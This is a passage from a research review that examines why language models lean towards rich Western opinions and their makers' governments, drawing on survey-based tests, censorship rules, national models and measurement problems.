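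These workers labelled recordings of an agent's clicks and keystrokes, rather than choosing which answers they preferred. Following detailed written guidelines, they marked which subgoal each step served and whether it made progress. When a second person labelled the same steps independently, agreement ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the task left so little room for personal judgement, a workforce drawn entirely from poorer countries is no evidence that a model has absorbed opinions from those countries. If the same vendors also supply workers for preference data, those workers may come from a similar pool, but a single benchmark is not enough to establish that.

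Even with looser instructions, hiring a wider range of annotators may help less than expected. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, accept that alignment confines a model to a narrow group's preferences, but doubt that a more varied workforce would fix this. Like Varshney, they argue that annotators tend to follow the client's values, partly because failing strict quality requirements can mean unpaid overtime. A developer who wants to learn what Bangladeshis think would have to tell annotators so and pay them for honest disagreement.

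### When a model does the comparing

AI feedback makes annotators' nationality even less important, because the model is trained directly on fewer of their judgements. Chalkidis quotes Meta's statement that most of its training data for Llama 3 was "model-generated", and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain in their most recent reports whether or how they use human judgements.

The cost of human work gives developers a strong reason to make this change. People spent more than 5,000 hours on the labels for *OSWorld-Pro*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, labelled the same tasks for about $250. On a score where 100 means a perfect match with the final human labels, the model reached 97 for identifying which subgoal a step served, and a human reviewer working alone reached 98. For deciding whether a subgoal was achievable, the model scored 62 and the reviewer 92. Wang and colleagues suspect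 that this question is more subjective. The project still needed people to find out where the model's judgement went wrong.

Human opinion still enters through the judge model's training. A judge trained on the American comparisons from 2022, or on the output of a model that was, can apply those preferences to millions of new answers long after the annotators finished their work. The judge's pre-training text also affects its judgments, so AI feedback may shift influence from annotators back to the people who write web pages.

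The other route is the written principles that the judge applies, which company staff usually draft. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans, and nobody from other countries, to help write an alternative constitution. According to Peter and Devlin, the company acknowledged that the result overlapped little with its own constitution, but adopted only one of the public's principles in later models.

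If unrepresentative samples are the cause, AI feedback changes which sample matters. A developer who doubles the number of Kenyan annotators but keeps the same judge model and principles may have corrected a part of the process that now has little influence on the resulting model.

### Whose opinions the models give

Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers give a model questions from an international opinion survey and compare its answers with those of people in each country.

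Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues built the best-known version, GlobalOpinionQA, for their 2023 paper *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's global surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They compared the probability that one of Anthropic's models gave each option with the percentage of people in each country who chose it. The similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of percentages are, so 1 means identical.

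The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The view predicts this, because most of the pre-training text was in English and the human feedback came mainly from North Americans.

Two other results fit this view less well. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent when asked whether that or a good democracy is more important. In the surveys, 41 percent of Americans chose a strong economy, as did 49 percent of people in Turkey and 83 percent in Russia, so the model was far from typical American opinion too on this question. Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of training on human feedback and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. If American annotators had caused the resemblance, more of their feedback should have strengthened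 it. This points towards pre-training, though only a direct comparison of a model before and after alignment could separate the effects of the two stages.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024) compared five OpenAI models with 107 countries and territories on only ten questions. The questions cover matters such as religion, authority, trust, abortion and homosexuality, and political scientists use them to place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. One axis of the map runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones.

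Tao and colleagues told each model to answer as an average human being, and varied the wording ten times for every model except the oldest. They then measured how far each model's average position on the map was from each country. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan, 4.00 from Libya and 3.95 from Ghana. All five models leaned towards self-expression. The researchers suggested that the English prompts, the training text and the values of developers based in the United States might be causes, but they could not separate the three.

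The Finland result is odd if a model simply averages the countries that supply its data, because Finland has under six million people and produces a tiny part of the web. One possible explanation is that the people who write most English text online are better educated and less religious than their compatriots, which puts them closer to the average Finn than to the average American. If so, a developer who checked only how much data came from each country would miss the main imbalance, which is in education and religious belief.

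The origins of InstructGPT's annotators are a similar problem for this view. OpenAI brought human feedback into its chat models with GPT-3.5-turbo, which was markedly more secular than GPT-3 and expressed values closest to Sweden's. Tao and colleagues suggest that cultural bias in the feedback may have caused the shift. But if the annotators resembled InstructGPT's and passed on the values of the Philippines and Bangladesh, both very religious countries, the model should have become more traditional. OpenAI may have used different annotators by then, but it is at least as likely that the screening and guidelines mattered more than where the annotators came from.

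Later replications on newer models have confirmed the general lean. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) put 144 questions from the World Values Survey to eight models, including GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and compared the answers with survey responses from 66 countries and regions. On a scale of closeness from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.89 for Chile, but only 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. They were not especially close to China's, which bears on the separate question of whether a model's answers favor the country where it was made.

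A country whose opinions are near the world average is easy to match, so Liu and colleagues checked whether the model matched each country better than the average of all countries' answers did. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the average did, and it matched some other rich countries better. It did worse than the average for most countries, especially developing ones such as Myanmar, Egypt and Libya. Its answers were also close to opinion in Mongolia and Slovakia, even though neither produces much of the web's text. Liu and colleagues conclude that the amount of text from a country is not enough to predict how well a model matches it.

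*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the ten-question test on twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including the four Chinese models, all fell on the self-expression side. Their exact positions are much less certain than which side they fall on, because in 42 percent of the model-question pairs the variation from wording and chance was larger than the differences between models.

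### Missing opinions or a skewed default

A model that misrepresents a country's opinions by default can still represent them more accurately when the country is named. Tao and colleagues asked the models to answer as someone born and living in a named country. The average distance for GPT-4o fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) asked four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate the spread of answers in 40 named countries. The models generally placed each country near its latest surveyed position, but their estimates lagged several years behind and captured only part of the change in opinion.

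So the training text evidently contains a good deal about what Jordanians think. This weakens the simplest form of the sampling view, that the opinions of poorer countries are absent from the data. The better-supported version is that their opinions are present but have too little influence on a model's answer when nobody names a country.

Asking in the local language does not reliably change that default. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 questions in seven languages, covering thirteen language-country combinations. They measured the gap between each model's answers and local opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much each kind of prompt narrowed it.

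| Model | Gap at the start | Narrowed by using the local language | Narrowed by asking how a person from the country would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | −0.005 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | −0.010 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36–0.37 | 0.012 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.31–0.32 | −0.034 | 0.034 |

A negative number means that the answers moved further from local opinion. Switching language made the match slightly worse for three of the four models. Asking for a forecast improved the match for all four, but even GPT-5.4 and Gemini closed only about a fifth of the gap. The match improved most on conspicuous subjects such as religion and gender roles, and only a little on trust in institutions and democracy.

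Liu and colleagues found more benefit from language. Asking in Chinese rather than English raised the models' average closeness to Chinese opinion from 0.81 to 0.84, and matching the language helped in over 82 percent of their 240 tests. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues asked models to spread percentages over the possible answers, which is close to forecasting a population's views. When Wedgwood and colleagues tested language on its own, they simply asked the question, which is closer to ordinary use because few people ask a chatbot for a distribution of views.

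Naming a country can also produce a caricature. When Durmus and colleagues asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model put 74 percent on "morally unacceptable" and 0.5 percent on "morally acceptable". About 31 percent of Russians had chosen the first answer and 42 percent the second. In tests by Tao and colleagues, naming Finland moved GPT-4o's answers further from Finnish ones, from a distance of 0.20 to 2.43.

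### What a different pool would change

Even if a developer finds the missing annotators and they give their own opinions, the benefit depends on how training combines their choices. For example, two groups of annotators might compare answers *a* and *b*, with group A preferring *a* 90 percent of the time and group B only 20 percent. If group A supplies 80 percent of the judgements, *a* wins 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76 percent of comparisons. With equal groups it wins 55 percent, and if group B supplies 80 percent it wins 34 percent.

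The reward gap is the log-odds of these results, which for 76 percent is 1.15. If the base model is equally likely to give either answer and β is 5, the tuned model's log-odds are 5 × 1.15, or about 5.8, so it gives *a* 99.7 percent of the time. The table's last two columns show how often a member of each group would then get the answer they picked.

| Pool (A/B) | Comparisons *a* wins | Tuned model gives *a* | Group A satisfied | Group B satisfied |
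|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 76% | 99.7% | 90% | 20% |
| 50/50 | 55% | 73% | 69% | 36% |
| 20/80 | 34% | 3.5% | 13% | 78% |

Tuning at this strength turns a large majority into near-unanimity and widens even a narrow one. But this effect alone does not explain why Anthropic's model gave "a strong economy" a probability of only 1.35 percent. With the same β and an evenly split base model, an option that 41 percent of annotators favoured would appear about 14 percent of the time.

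Equal pooling helps group B, but most of the time it still gets the answer it dislikes, because group A is more united. If group B had preferred *b* 90 percent of the time instead of 80, the equal pool would have produced an even split. A united minority can also outvote a divided majority, since *a* wins as long as group A makes up more than about 43 percent of the pool.

Recruitment therefore has very uneven effects. Cutting group A from 80 to 60 percent of the pool would take a large effort, but the model would still answer *a* 92 percent of the time. A similar change nearer the tipping point would reverse the usual answer. Matching the pool to the world's population would not satisfy everyone either. High-income countries have about a sixth of the world's people, so if group A stood for them, a proportional pool would look more like the bottom row of the table, and group A's answer would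 almost disappear.

A developer can do more than hire more annotators and add their votes to the same total. With β at 1, the equal pool would give a split of 55 to 45, much closer to what the annotators said. The developer could also record who made each judgement and train the model to answer the two groups differently, which some newer preference datasets make possible.

AI feedback further reduces the effect of who is recruited. Suppose a judge model makes nine tenths of the comparisons and picks *a* 80 percent of the time, while people make the rest. Switching the human pool from 80/20 to 20/80 then lowers *a*'s share of wins only from about 80 to 75 percent. At the same β of 5, the tuned model would give *a* 99.9 percent of the time before the switch and 99.6 percent after.

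## The view that models side with the country that makes them

Chinese and American developers draw on much of the same web, so if skewed samples explained everything, their models should lean much the same way. In the value surveys, the Chinese models did lean the same way as the American ones on general values.

Models' answers to questions about Taiwan or Xinjiang suggest a different pattern, so some researchers look for the source of bias in the state where the developer works. They think the important division is between countries that build leading models and countries that don't. The United States and China are rivals within the first group, and nearly every other country is in the second, which puts Germany in roughly the same position as Ghana. If they are right, American and Chinese models should disagree most on issues where the two governments disagree.

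### Seven disputes

An early comparison, *Echoes of Power* (2025), put 50 questions on international affairs to ChatGPT and DeepSeek and found that each reflected the interests of its maker's country, though two models are too few to support a general rule. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), whose current version covers models from 2026, tested five Chinese models, five American ones and France's Mistral on seven disputes. The models rated statements from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", including one that a formal US promise to defend Taiwan would help stability in the area more than it would harm it.

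Because some models agree with almost anything, every statement also had a reversed version, in this case that the promise would harm stability more than it would help. Guey and colleagues scored answers from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American) and averaged the two versions. A model that agrees with both gets +1 for one and −1 for the other, so its average is 0. Mistral agreed more readily than any other model and had a neutral average of +0.05. Qwen's answers depended just as much on the framing, but its average was still −0.73.

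All five Chinese models leaned towards China, with an average of −0.75. The American models leaned towards the United States less strongly and less consistently, averaging +0.12 and ranging from −0.28 to +0.52. Chalkidis, summarising an earlier version of the study, wrote that American models favour American positions, but the newer figures support this only weakly. They fit better with the earlier finding that American models voted very differently from the United States on United Nations resolutions.

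"Pro-China" is also a loose label, since each dispute had only one statement. The American models scored −0.39 on tariffs because they tended to rate tariffs on Chinese goods as disrupting trade more than they protect economic security, a view many American economists would share. The gap between the two groups was only 0.14 on alternatives to the dollar, but 1.18 on Xinjiang and 1.50 on Taiwan, where China's government sees its sovereignty at stake.

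### A contrary result from history

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this view in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*. For 109 historical events involving China, Britain, the United States or the Soviet Union, they wrote a statement of each side's position and asked four models which was correct. The models could also answer "both equally" or "neither". According to Chalkidis, the results show that models consistently favour Western accounts, even models made in China or Russia.

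Russia's GigaChat-Max strongly favored the American position over the Chinese one, choosing it 71 percent of the time against 14 percent. China's Qwen 2.5 favored the American position only slightly, by 31 percent to 21, and most often called the two equally correct (38 percent). There were only 14 events between these two countries, and each model judged each event three times, so Qwen's percentages represent 13 answers for the American position and nine for the Chinese.

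GigaChat's choice of the American side may have had little to do with America. The statements did not at first identify whose position they gave. When Salnikov and colleagues added the countries' names, GigaChat's support for the American side dropped to 14 percent, and it mostly answered that both were equally correct. Its earlier choices apparently depended on the wording or the argument. Salnikov and colleagues disclose that they wrote some of the material with the help of Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, so one side's case may have been better written. GPT-4o mini still chose the American side 71 percent of the time with the names included.

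The two studies are compatible if Chinese developers train their models carefully on current disputes such as Taiwan but leave much of the history as the web presents it. The preference is also easy to override. When told to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four models chose the Chinese position at least 93 percent of the time.

### The language of the question

In the study by Guey and colleagues, all 11 models gave answers more favourable to China when the question was in Mandarin. The average shift was 0.84, about as large as the gap between Chinese and American models. Asking in Portuguese, which is not the main language of either country, moved the scores by only 0.12. The table gives the scores for the statement that American sanctions over Xinjiang are more a response to real human rights concerns than an intrusion into China's domestic affairs.

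| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.68 | −1.98 |
| GLM 5.1 | −0.16 | −0.80 |
| ByteDance Seed 2.0 Lite | 0.00 | −1.82 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.01 | −1.98 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.09 | −1.52 |
| Mistral Small | 0.78 | −0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −0.04 | −0.57 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.63 | −1.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
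| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | −0.38 |

The American models' average in Mandarin (−0.32) is almost the same as the Chinese models' average in English (−0.35). On this question, the language predicts a model's answer about as well as its country of origin does. A score of zero does not necessarily mean a balanced answer, though. ByteDance's model took no side in 53 percent of its answers on Xinjiang, evidently most of them in English.

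State media are a likely cause of the shift. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent, about 41 times the number that matched Chinese Wikipedia. They then further pre-trained Meta's Llama 2 on such articles. After only 6,400 documents, nearly 80 percent of the model's answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers.

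This shows that state media can change a model's answers, but not how much they have changed those of any commercial model. But Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries that each have one dominant language. They found that where the press was less free, commercial models answering in the country's language were more favourable to its government. A state can therefore influence foreign models without building any, if it controls most of what people write in its language. This would be much harder for a government whose citizens write in English, French or Spanish.

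The effect of language is less consistent outside China. In *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (2026) had six models play a war game about a fictional sea dispute resembling the one between Turkey and Greece, ten times in English and ten times in Turkish. Another model rated their statements for threats and ultimatums on a scale from 0 to 1. Meta's Llama 4 was more threatening in Turkish (0.765) than in English (0.645), while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was less threatening in Turkish (0.185) than in English (0.480). DeepSeek-R1 also scored lower in Turkish, and GPT-4o's score hardly changed.

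Llama and Gemini are both American, so their makers' country cannot explain why they moved in opposite directions, but their roles might. Llama always played the state that resembles Greece, which Turkish texts often describe as an adversary, and Gemini always played the one that resembles the United States. Mehmetcik acknowledges that the models should have swapped roles, and that ten games per language can reveal only large effects. The paper attributes GPT-4o's steadiness to improvements OpenAI made after GPT-5.5, which had shifted strongly in an earlier run. This explanation is certainly wrong, because GPT-4o is the older model.

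### What Chinese rules require

An obvious possible cause of the Chinese models' unanimity is Chinese law, which regulates what they may say about politics. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the Interim Measures, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Under Article 17, a company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator before release. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing.

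Companies must also use lawful training data and prevent banned content by screening it and retraining their models. The regulator checks compliance. After a campaign in 2025, it reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that 360 had improved its blocking of politically sensitive material. The rules can affect the pre-training text, the model's later training, and the filters companies put on the finished product.

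Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No foreign model refused more than 2.8 percent. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

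Pan and Xu considered other explanations. If censored training text were the main cause, a model should refuse far more in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. If Chinese developers were just less skilled or served different customers, the gap between models should persist on harmless questions, but it mostly disappeared. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the test that predated the rules, refused least, though Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain this. They do not claim to have proved that regulation is the cause.

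Guey and colleagues found that language mattered about as much as the developer, while Pan and Xu found that it mattered much less. This may be because Guey and colleagues measured slant and Pan and Xu measured refusals. A model can pick up a slant directly from its training text, but a company usually has to train refusals deliberately, and they then apply in both languages.

Later tests have mostly found the same problem, though it varies by model and language. NIST, the American standards agency, found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many false or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. Its AI testing centre, CAISI, later reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English, with very few in Spanish or Arabic. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne*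 (2026), a Czech news report, describes a test by the German company Aleph Alpha on 967 sensitive topics, in which models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers 17 to 41 percent of the time. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reported that Qwen had "no memory of Tiananmen Square".

Not every Chinese model behaves like this. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights. The model answered "Yes" and cited the United Nations, journalists and academics. Ozerov concludes that the common view of Chinese models as impenetrably pro-party is too simple.

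Several of these testers have a stake in the result. NIST belongs to a rival government, and Aleph Alpha sells AI itself. Ozerov's definition of bias could also include favourable but accurate answers, because it counts an answer as leaning towards China if, among other things, it describes the government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. The American government may also be publishing less evidence. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained in an August letter that CAISI no longer publishes its results on Chinese narratives.

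### Building on a Chinese model

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and retrain them. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent after January 2025. Open-weight models are attractive to a university or ministry that cannot afford to pre-train its own. A downloaded model also keeps working if relations with the supplier worsen, while a service rented from an American company may not.

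People who download a DeepSeek model do not get the filter on the company's website, but they do get any censorship the company trained into the model. That censorship can still disappear in later versions. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes an open DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, trained on the first one's output, said that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

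Developers should not count on this happening by itself. Suppose a downloaded model denies the camps 95 percent of the time. Under the formula for preference tuning, with β at 1, an accurate answer becomes as likely as a denial only if its reward is about 2.9 higher. Annotators would have to prefer the accurate answer 95 times in 100, and a team making an assistant for maize farmers has no reason to collect such comparisons. Checking only political questions may not be enough, since CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* cites a study that found party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's answers on non-political subjects.

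For most countries, a model's position on Taiwan matters less than its position on China's dealings with them. Guey and colleagues included one such subject, the Belt and Road Initiative, under which China finances ports, railways and power stations abroad. They asked models whether they agreed that it was more a genuine development programme than an instrument of geopolitical influence. In Mandarin, the five Chinese models agreed strongly, with an average score of −1.56. In English they averaged +0.11, and two of them leaned towards calling it an instrument of influence. An official in Nairobi who asks in English would therefore get a fairly neutral answer from most of these models.

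Guey and colleagues tested models on disputes between the two countries that build most leading models, and Salnikov and colleagues covered four great powers. Both studies show that models from different builder countries disagree with each other, but neither shows that those models work against countries that build none.

### National and regional models

If models side with the countries that make them, the natural remedy is for more countries to make their own. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) trace part of South Korea's interest in building its own model to an answer GPT-4 gave about the islets of Dokdo, which South Korea controls and Japan claims. GPT-4 said that their ownership was in dispute, which contradicts the South Korean government's position, and this helped prompt calls for a Korean model.

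Projects differ widely in how much they build themselves. Switzerland's public universities released Apertus in September 2025 after training it from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 40 percent of them in languages other than English. Singapore's SEA-LION began with models trained from scratch, but its developers made later versions by training Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma further on Southeast Asian text, and a version released in November 2025 started from Alibaba's Qwen. According to Yew and colleagues, supporters of SEA-LION say it handles Indonesian languages better than the leading companies' models. South Korea has tried to enforce independence. In January 2026 its government dropped the technology company Naver from a competition to build a national model because Naver's entry included a component from Qwen.

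A regional model built on an American or Chinese one may inherit some of that model's values, as reward models do. Training one from scratch avoids this but costs far more, and a national model that performs worse than ChatGPT may attract few users. A model can also write excellent Indonesian and still give the opinions it learned in English.

Regional models can differ ideologically from other models. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had each of 19 models describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages, and then rate how favourable its own descriptions were. Teuken, a German model whose developers meant it to reflect European values, stood apart from the rest in French and Spanish. Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia, were at the conservative and nationalist end of the range. Buyl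 and colleagues also found clear differences among American models, so models from the same country do not necessarily share an ideology. They could not determine how much of any difference came from training text, deliberate choices or local law.

### Sovereignty as a product

Many of the firms that sell "sovereign AI" are the foreign suppliers it is meant to replace. Yew and colleagues describe companies offering governments sovereign data centres, clouds and language models. They reproduce a 2024 map that the American chipmaker Nvidia showed investors to advertise its part in such projects worldwide. They compare this with the oil concessions of the twentieth century, when American and British companies obtained exclusive rights to land in the Middle East and the host countries did not control the oil industries on their territory.

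The comparison is imperfect, as Yew and colleagues admit. Oil companies wanted something only the host country had, while AI companies sell a product that could in principle be made anywhere. They argue, however, that the seller may still extract data and other resources from the buyer, and they recommend measuring how much technology a project actually transfers and tracing where its data goes.

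Some kinds of dependence also matter more than others. The Swiss project Apertus ran on Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could not take the finished model away. A ministry that rents a "sovereign" cloud could lose the service when the contract ends. A country's independence is better measured by what it could still run, repair and retrain after its supplier left than by the nationality of the brand.

### Governments and their people

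A national model may also serve the state better than it serves citizens. Yew and colleagues quote Jiang and Belli, who warn that governments may use digital sovereignty "to disguise ambitions to intensify control". The Dokdo case shows how easily this can happen in a democracy. GPT-4's answer was accurate, since Japan does claim the islets. A model that denied the dispute would please the South Korean government but leave Koreans less informed.

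China has gone furthest with national models, and its example supports the objection that a national model can follow the government without being especially representative of the people. Chinese models follow the state on Taiwan and Xinjiang, but DeepSeek-R1 was not especially close to Chinese public opinion on everyday values. National models can also leave out minorities. Yew and colleagues point to Indigenous nations in Canada, which since 1998 have claimed ownership and control of data about themselves against the federal government.

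*Whose Truth?* (Janowicz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single model that varies its answers by place, rather than a separate model for every country. Google Maps similarly draws different borders for users in different countries. A model counts as "geo-aligned" if, for every question and place, the mix of answers it gives stays within a set distance of the locally appropriate mix.

Their example is whether an American can buy the decongestant pseudoephedrine over the counter. Suppose the right mix of answers is "yes, with identification" 80 percent of the time, "only on prescription" 15 percent, and a warning about sports doping 5 percent. A model that gives the first answer 99.8 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two is 0.77 away from that mix by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A model that gives the three answers 70, 20 and 10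 percent of the time is 0.03 away.

The method works when someone can establish the right mix, as a pharmacist could here. Janowicz and colleagues also mention Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim. If governments decide what is locally appropriate, the model will give users in each country their government's version and count as perfectly aligned in both. If the developer relies on public opinion instead, it still has to choose whether to ask Indians, Pakistanis or the people who live in Kashmir.

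## The view that the bias is mismeasured or partly justified

The explanations based on colonial history, unrepresentative samples and the developer's country all assume that models have a measurable bias and that the bias is a fault. Some researchers doubt one or both assumptions, arguing that survey tests of models give unstable results, that annotators' judgements may not be real preferences, and that agreeing with Western opinion sometimes means respecting human rights.

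### Unstable answers

Much of the evidence that models lean towards rich Western countries comes from survey questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much the answers depend on the format of the question. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, changing only the order of the options and whether the model had to reply with a number or with the option's wording. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the test, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

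Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural values in a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models judged the letters. The models' preferences shifted when the researchers asked for separate ratings instead of a comparison, changed the number of points on the scale, or cast the model as a career coach instead of a hiring manager. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions.

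Leaving out a neutral answer option can even create an apparent preference. An earlier study made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued American lives less than Chinese or Pakistani ones. When Khan and colleagues let the model answer "no preference", it did so for every pair among the 11 countries. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries reappeared. The neutral answers do not prove that the model is unbiased, since it may have learned to give them, and a hidden preference could still matter when a task forces a choice. But the ranking only describes how the model answers when it has to choose.

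*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann et al., 2024) examines the Political Compass Test, a quiz of 62 propositions with no neutral option. Most of the ten models tested often did not choose an answer, and even the one that answered most often gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions. Testers therefore usually add an instruction that forces a choice. Röttger and colleagues used such an instruction and reworded the opening question in ten ways, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Across these wordings, Mistral 7B gave contradictory answers on 14 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. For each model, the two most distant results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the test's political map.

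They then asked the same two models for free text, such as a blog post that takes a clear side. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in multiple-choice form but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did this with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. This suggests that at least one of the formats pushed the models to agree or disagree regardless of the subject.

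Measured bias also depends on how a program turns a model's probabilities into text. It can always take the most likely next word or sample from the probabilities, as chatbots usually do. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared the two methods on 143 questions from the World Values Survey. When a small Mistral model reasoned before answering, its mean squared difference from American opinion was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 with the most likely words. For comparison, the difference between Germans and Iranians is 0.069. Depending on the method, then, the same model looked either about as close to Americans as another Western country is, or much further from them than Iranians are from Germans.

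Surveys can also make a model look more representative than it is, because a model can match a country's average answers without matching how its people's opinions are related. For instance, people who want a larger role for religion may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. In the setting where Mistral's average answers were closest to American ones, the correlations between its answers differed from the American correlations more than those of any two countries in the study differed from each other. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models portrayed different countries as nearly alike and close to the middle of most scales, which would make any country with moderate views look well represented.

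### What survives rewording

Unstable measurements can still be informative if researchers repeat them. Suppose rewording a question typically shifts a model's answer by 0.2, nearly twice the spread between countries. The average over 25 independent rewordings is then uncertain by only 0.2 ÷ √25 = 0.04. Averaging removes only errors that cancel out, so it can't correct for a missing neutral option or a format that encourages agreement. Testers have to design their tests to avoid these problems, as Guey and colleagues did by reversing every statement in their study of geopolitical disputes.

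Nguyen and Ahmad confirmed the Western lean but not the models' exact positions. They also varied the tone of the instructions, which moved one model by 2.4 units on the Inglehart–Welzel map, about as far as GPT-4o was from the average country in the test by Tao and colleagues. But friendly and combative instructions both moved the models, on average, further towards self-expression and secular values, so the neutral wording had not created the lean.

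Newer models are also sensitive to rewording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its score for how justifiable homosexuality is in 25 of 29 rewordings, although the standard deviation was only 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. Refusals are a harder problem. Llama 3.1 8B did not answer about homosexuality or abortion under any of 30 prompts, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, did not answer about national pride. These are among the subjects on which countries differ most, so safety training can remove the answers that a test of cultural bias needs.

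Researchers also disagree about how stable models are compared with people. Röttger and colleagues judged models much less stable than people. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) found models fairly consistent across paraphrases, translations and kinds of task, with some exceptions, and about as consistent as its human participants. Khan and colleagues do not think their results make cultural tests fundamentally invalid.

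*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), a later project with the same lead author as the Political Compass study, gives a good answer to the objection that real users don't ask chatbots survey questions. It combines 3,916 templates from real requests for writing help, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. The researchers tested eight models on 1,000 of the templates and had another model classify the stance of each text. Each model took a single stance in at least half of its texts on more than 70 percent of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues, favouring or opposing 111 of them and staying neutral on 69.

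So models have fairly stable default positions in ordinary use. The positions were very similar across the eight models, which included three versions of China's Qwen. On 20 issues, all eight were much closer to Democratic than to Republican voters in the United States. But the project did not compare the texts with opinion in other countries, so this shows only a lean within American politics.

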